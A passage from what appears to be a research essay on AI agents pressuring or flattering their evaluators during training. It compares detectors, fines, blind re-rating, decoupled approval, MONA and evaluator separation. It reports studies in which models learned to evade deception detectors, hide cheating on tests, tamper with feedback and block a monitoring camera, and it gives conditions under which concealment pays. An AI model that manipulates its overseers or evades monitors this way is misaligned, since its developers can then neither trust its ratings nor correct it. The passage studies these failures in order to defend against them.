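| Nothing | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Drops flagged approvals | +0.05 | +0.40 | 0.35 |
| Counts flagged approvals as 0 | −0.40 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| Counts flagged approvals as −1 | −1.30 | +0.10 | 1.40 |
| Trains only on blind judgments, flagged or not | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

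When a flagged item is dropped, the system learns nothing from that attempt, but it still learns from the attempts the detector misses. Scoring the item zero or imposing a fine also pushes the system away from flagged behavior, which trains it against the detector. The advantage of subtle pressure doubles when a zero replaces dropping, and doubles again when a fine replaces the zero. A system can lose up to that much by being subtle, for example because subtle pressure works less often, and still do better than it would with obvious pressure.

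Fines reduce the gain from subtle pressure more than any other response that relies on the detector. In this example, any fine above 1.5 would make even subtle pressure a net loss for the AI. But to set the fine, the developer would have to know that the detector catches 20% of subtle pressure, and the developer can't learn that from the flags. If training produced a form of pressure that the detector caught only 2% of the time, the fine would have to exceed 24.

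Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a general condition for cheating of any kind. Hidden cheating pays better than open cheating when

(1 + φ)(d_O − d_K) > c

Here d_O and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating, c is what the system loses by concealing its cheating, and φ is the fine, measured in rewards. If φ is zero, a system that is caught loses only its reward.

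The model also predicts where hidden cheating will occur. When a system is confident that it can do a task honestly, honest work brings the most reward, and a penalty restores it. The system hides its cheating on tasks that it may be unable to do. In one of Hochberg's examples, this happens once the system estimates a more than 8% chance that the task is impossible. This is discouraging for approvals, because an agent already has the most reason to press for approval when its work is weak.

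A penalty may seem to work for a while, because hidden cheating is rare at first and takes time to spread. In one of Hochberg's simulations, the detector used in training eventually flagged about a tenth as many episodes as before. By then, a second detector not used in training was flagging six times as many episodes as the first.

Rewarding candor can prevent some of this. Hochberg considers a reward for correctly reporting that a task can't be done, with checks on a sample of the reports. A coding agent might earn partial credit for admitting that one test still fails and that it doesn't know why. The timing seems to matter. When Hochberg simulated a single network that handled all tasks, introducing the reward together with the penalty often failed to displace hidden cheating. Rewarding honest reports from the start worked in nearly all runs.

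According to Hochberg, when OpenAI's monitors flag samples for misaligned behavior in training, the company leaves their rewards unchanged because removing them might select for concealment. This keeps the monitors informative, but training continues to reward the behavior they find. A developer that did the same with feedback given under pressure would knowingly train on bad judgments.

Random checks avoid that choice. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, argue that rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases will be audited. Blind re-rating meets the first condition fairly well when the work is a patch, because a faulty patch still fails its tests however the agent words its messages. A developer could select 10% of the work at random, have blind reviewers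 judge it, and train only on their judgments. Pressuring the original evaluator would then gain the agent nothing, but the developer would lose 90% of its potential data.

### What happened when researchers trained against detectors

Nobody appears to have trained a system against a detector of pressured feedback. In experiments that trained models against detectors of lying and cheating, some models became honest and others learned to evade the detector.

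*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a feedback pipeline, in which a lie detector was added to the step where evaluators label answers. Some models that produced new answers throughout training learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. Models stayed honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept them close enough to their original behavior. Training on answers collected in advance kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.

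If the same holds for pressure, a developer would be safer filtering a fixed set of comparisons once than running the detector inside a live training loop. A system that keeps producing new messages has many chances to produce one the detector misses. A fixed set gives it fewer chances, but any subtle pressure that gets through the filter can still train the reward model to favor such pressure.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks that the models could cheat on by writing the expected test results into the code. Detectors examined the models' internal activity for signs of deception. Depending on the settings, the models either stayed honest or learned to evade detection.

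Hochberg reanalyzed the released results and counted the runs in which the model's pass rate on a visible test exceeded its pass rate on the full set by more than 30 percentage points. Such a gap suggests cheating but doesn't prove it. It appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty (72%), and the share fell to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty rose through three levels. This decline is good evidence against the view that penalties always backfire.

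A low deception score can be falsely reassuring. In the same data, 75 of the 119 penalized runs with a low score still had a gap of more than 10 points. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* makes a similar point about scheming: visible misbehavior may disappear because the model has stopped scheming or because it has become better at hiding it.

As for dropping flagged items versus penalizing them, Williams and colleagues tried both on their simulated users and found no clear winner.

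A developer that uses a detector in training should keep a second one out of training. Hochberg proposes comparing the two. If hidden pressure occurs in 4% of conversations, and the training detector catches 10% of it while the independent one catches 60%, the independent detector will flag an additional 2% of all conversations. That gap will close if hidden pressure disappears. The comparison works only if the developer knows how often each detector raises false alarms and how well each catches open pressure. The detectors can also agree because both miss the same hidden pressure, so they should rely on different evidence. For example, one could analyze the conversation while the other compares approvals with blind judgments of the same work.

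### Asking about a different action

Some designs try to prevent an AI from benefiting when it pressures its supervisor. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address the wider problem of training an agent that can interfere with any feedback it receives. Their agent chooses one action to carry out and, independently, another to ask about. The supervisor rates the second action, and training uses only that rating.

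To see why this helps, suppose an assistant can either fix a bug or praise the user. The user values the fix at 1 and the praise at 0, but praise puts her in such a good mood that she adds 3 to her next rating. In ordinary training, the fix earns 1 and the praise earns 3, so the assistant learns to praise her.

Under decoupled approval, the assistant's actions can still influence her ratings, but the influence no longer favors the action that caused it. For example, the assistant might praise her and then ask how she would rate a fix. If it praises her half the time, her good mood adds 1.5 on average to her rating of either action. The fix then averages 2.5 and the praise 1.5, a difference of 1, the same as without the flattery.

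Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving them. The approval methods in the table use short-sighted training, in which the agent learns only from the rating of a single action. Where a row gives two figures, each comes from a different learning algorithm.

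| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Before it was used in training, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent. An agent trained against it still learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. For an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, the same detector reduced the rate of tampering from 6% to 2%. Detectors may work best as a supplement to a design that has already removed the incentive to tamper.

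Much of the improvement came from short-sighted training alone, though decoupling reduced tampering further. The supervisor was also a program with accurate information about which actions were good. A human evaluator would have to judge actions that nobody carried out, which could be difficult if their effects were hard to predict.

The mathematical guarantee requires interference to shift the ratings of all actions equally. Flattery that puts someone in a generous mood might come close to meeting this requirement, but "Please approve this patch" fails it by favoring one patch in particular. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect the method can still help when the assumption fails. Decoupling is also of little use for approvals that authorize an action, since a reviewer deciding whether an agent may delete a database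 has to judge that deletion.

### Shortening the horizon

An agent that wears an evaluator down over six messages depends on training to give the early messages credit for the final approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

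reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of its future value

The overseer must make the forecast without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance. A third identical request would receive little reward, because a sensible overseer wouldn't expect it to improve the code.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

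- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that poor programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on tests it had never seen.
- A model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan without it. Ordinary training taught it to keep using nationality without alerting a monitor. With MONA, it did not.
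- An agent in a simple grid world could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. A fully short-sighted agent did the job properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

MONA doesn't prevent misbehavior that succeeds in one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and a single plea would be another. They also note that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of the current step. So MONA might reduce nagging or flattery that builds up over several steps, but the agent can gain as much as before by pressuring the overseer in the last message before the approval. How much MONA helps depends on what counts as a step. If the developer treats a whole conversation as one step, MONA offers no protection within it.

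The forecast is also hard to replace with a less demanding method. When the researchers based it on what happened after another AI model continued the task, the loan model went back to using nationality. This complicates asking evaluators to judge again after they have seen the results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts to hindsight for future, more capable systems, because a system rewarded for outcomes may learn to manipulate them. A later judgment is therefore safest when used to check the pipeline or when based on results the system can't influence.

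Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with one that had learned to predict good behavior from examples. The agent trained with the best version of this overseer never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer. When it failed, it usually didn't do the task at all. Heath's agents trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

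MONA may also stop a system from discovering good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems and suggest better monitoring instead.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the conversation

A much simpler step is to have someone who never talks with the agent judge its work. One person gives the agent instructions and answers its questions. Another receives the finished work, the test results and a short statement of reasons, then decides. The review software, not the agent, chooses the second person, and the agent can't write to them.

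Like decoupled approval, this works even if no one detects the pressure, because a plea that never reaches the evaluator can't affect her. It also makes it harder for the AI to tailor manipulation to her.

Without a statement of reasons from the agent, a reviewer might reject a patch for failing a test that the agent could have shown to be out of date. But if the statement could be any length, the agent could use it to plead with the reviewer. A form with separate fields for the change, the evidence and any known faults would leave less room for appeals. If the reviewer had a question, the agent could answer it once through the same form. Software could also remove praise and appeals before the reviewer saw the answer, although it would make some mistakes.

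Pressure can still get into the work itself, for example as a plea in a program's comments. Separation also costs more than asking the person already there, and is impractical for live multi-turn comparisons, as Lambert points out. It therefore suits reviewing code and authorizing risky actions much better than ordinary chat, where the user is often the only person who can judge the response.

### Objections to discounting

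The most serious objection to discounting flagged feedback is that it can disregard evaluators who changed their minds for good reasons. Suppose a sound argument persuades a reviewer, but the pipeline discards her approval because the agent also complained about being shut down. Dropping many such cases would also bias the data toward easy tasks that need no discussion.

Blind re-rating deals with much of this if the new reviewer sees the argument and the evidence but not the complaint. A good argument should persuade her too. The developer should also tell the original evaluator that it has flagged her approval, in case she can point to evidence that the detector missed. The developer will still lose some good judgments, particularly where the original evaluator knew the code far better than the new reviewer does.

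Discounting can also override people's real preferences. Many users like a warm assistant, and a developer that treats warmth as pressure would train it out against their wishes. Whether to discount warmth depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. Kindness makes a reply to someone who is grieving better, but it doesn't make a tax calculation more accurate. Developers can ask separately whether an answer was correct and whether it was pleasant, then discount flattery only in the correctness rating. People seem able to separate the two to some extent, as they did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

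Some users sincerely want an assistant that always agrees with them, and a developer that refuses to train for this is overriding their preference. The developer may have good reasons, such as the harm that agreement can do to the user or to other people, but it should present the refusal as a limit on the product rather than a correction for measurement error.

Developers could also claim that an AI pressured its users as a pretext for discarding ratings they don't like. If users prefer an older, friendlier model to its cheaper replacement, the company could say that the older model had flattered them into preferring it. This would be hard to challenge because it might be true. Choices about how to adjust ratings can change the result a great deal, as the style adjustments on public leaderboards did.

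A developer can make this abuse harder by setting its discounting rules before it sees which model they favor, keeping the original ratings, and publishing results with and without the discount. Someone outside the product team should check a sample of the discarded items. Hochberg argues that developers should report to an outside body the corrections they make in training and independent evidence of whether these worked. The same reports could include how many ratings a developer discounted and whether those ratings were favorable or unfavorable. No such body seems to have the necessary access yet.

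A distress appeal may contain true information. An agent that writes "I keep failing this test and I don't know what you want from me" may have been given a test that no program could pass. If AI systems can suffer, the message could also be evidence about the system's welfare. Deleting the message along with the approval it elicited would lose that information. Penalizing the message would be worse, because it could train the system to stay silent even when something is wrong.

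The developer can record the distress report separately from the score. The approval goes to a blind reviewer, and the report goes to someone who can examine the task and, if the developer takes the possibility of suffering seriously, to whoever is responsible for the system's welfare. The report should neither raise nor lower the system's reward. The developer can reward a claim that a test is broken once somebody has checked it, but nobody yet has a comparable way to verify a claim of suffering. Rewarding claims of suffering would therefore encourage systems to make them whether or not they were true.
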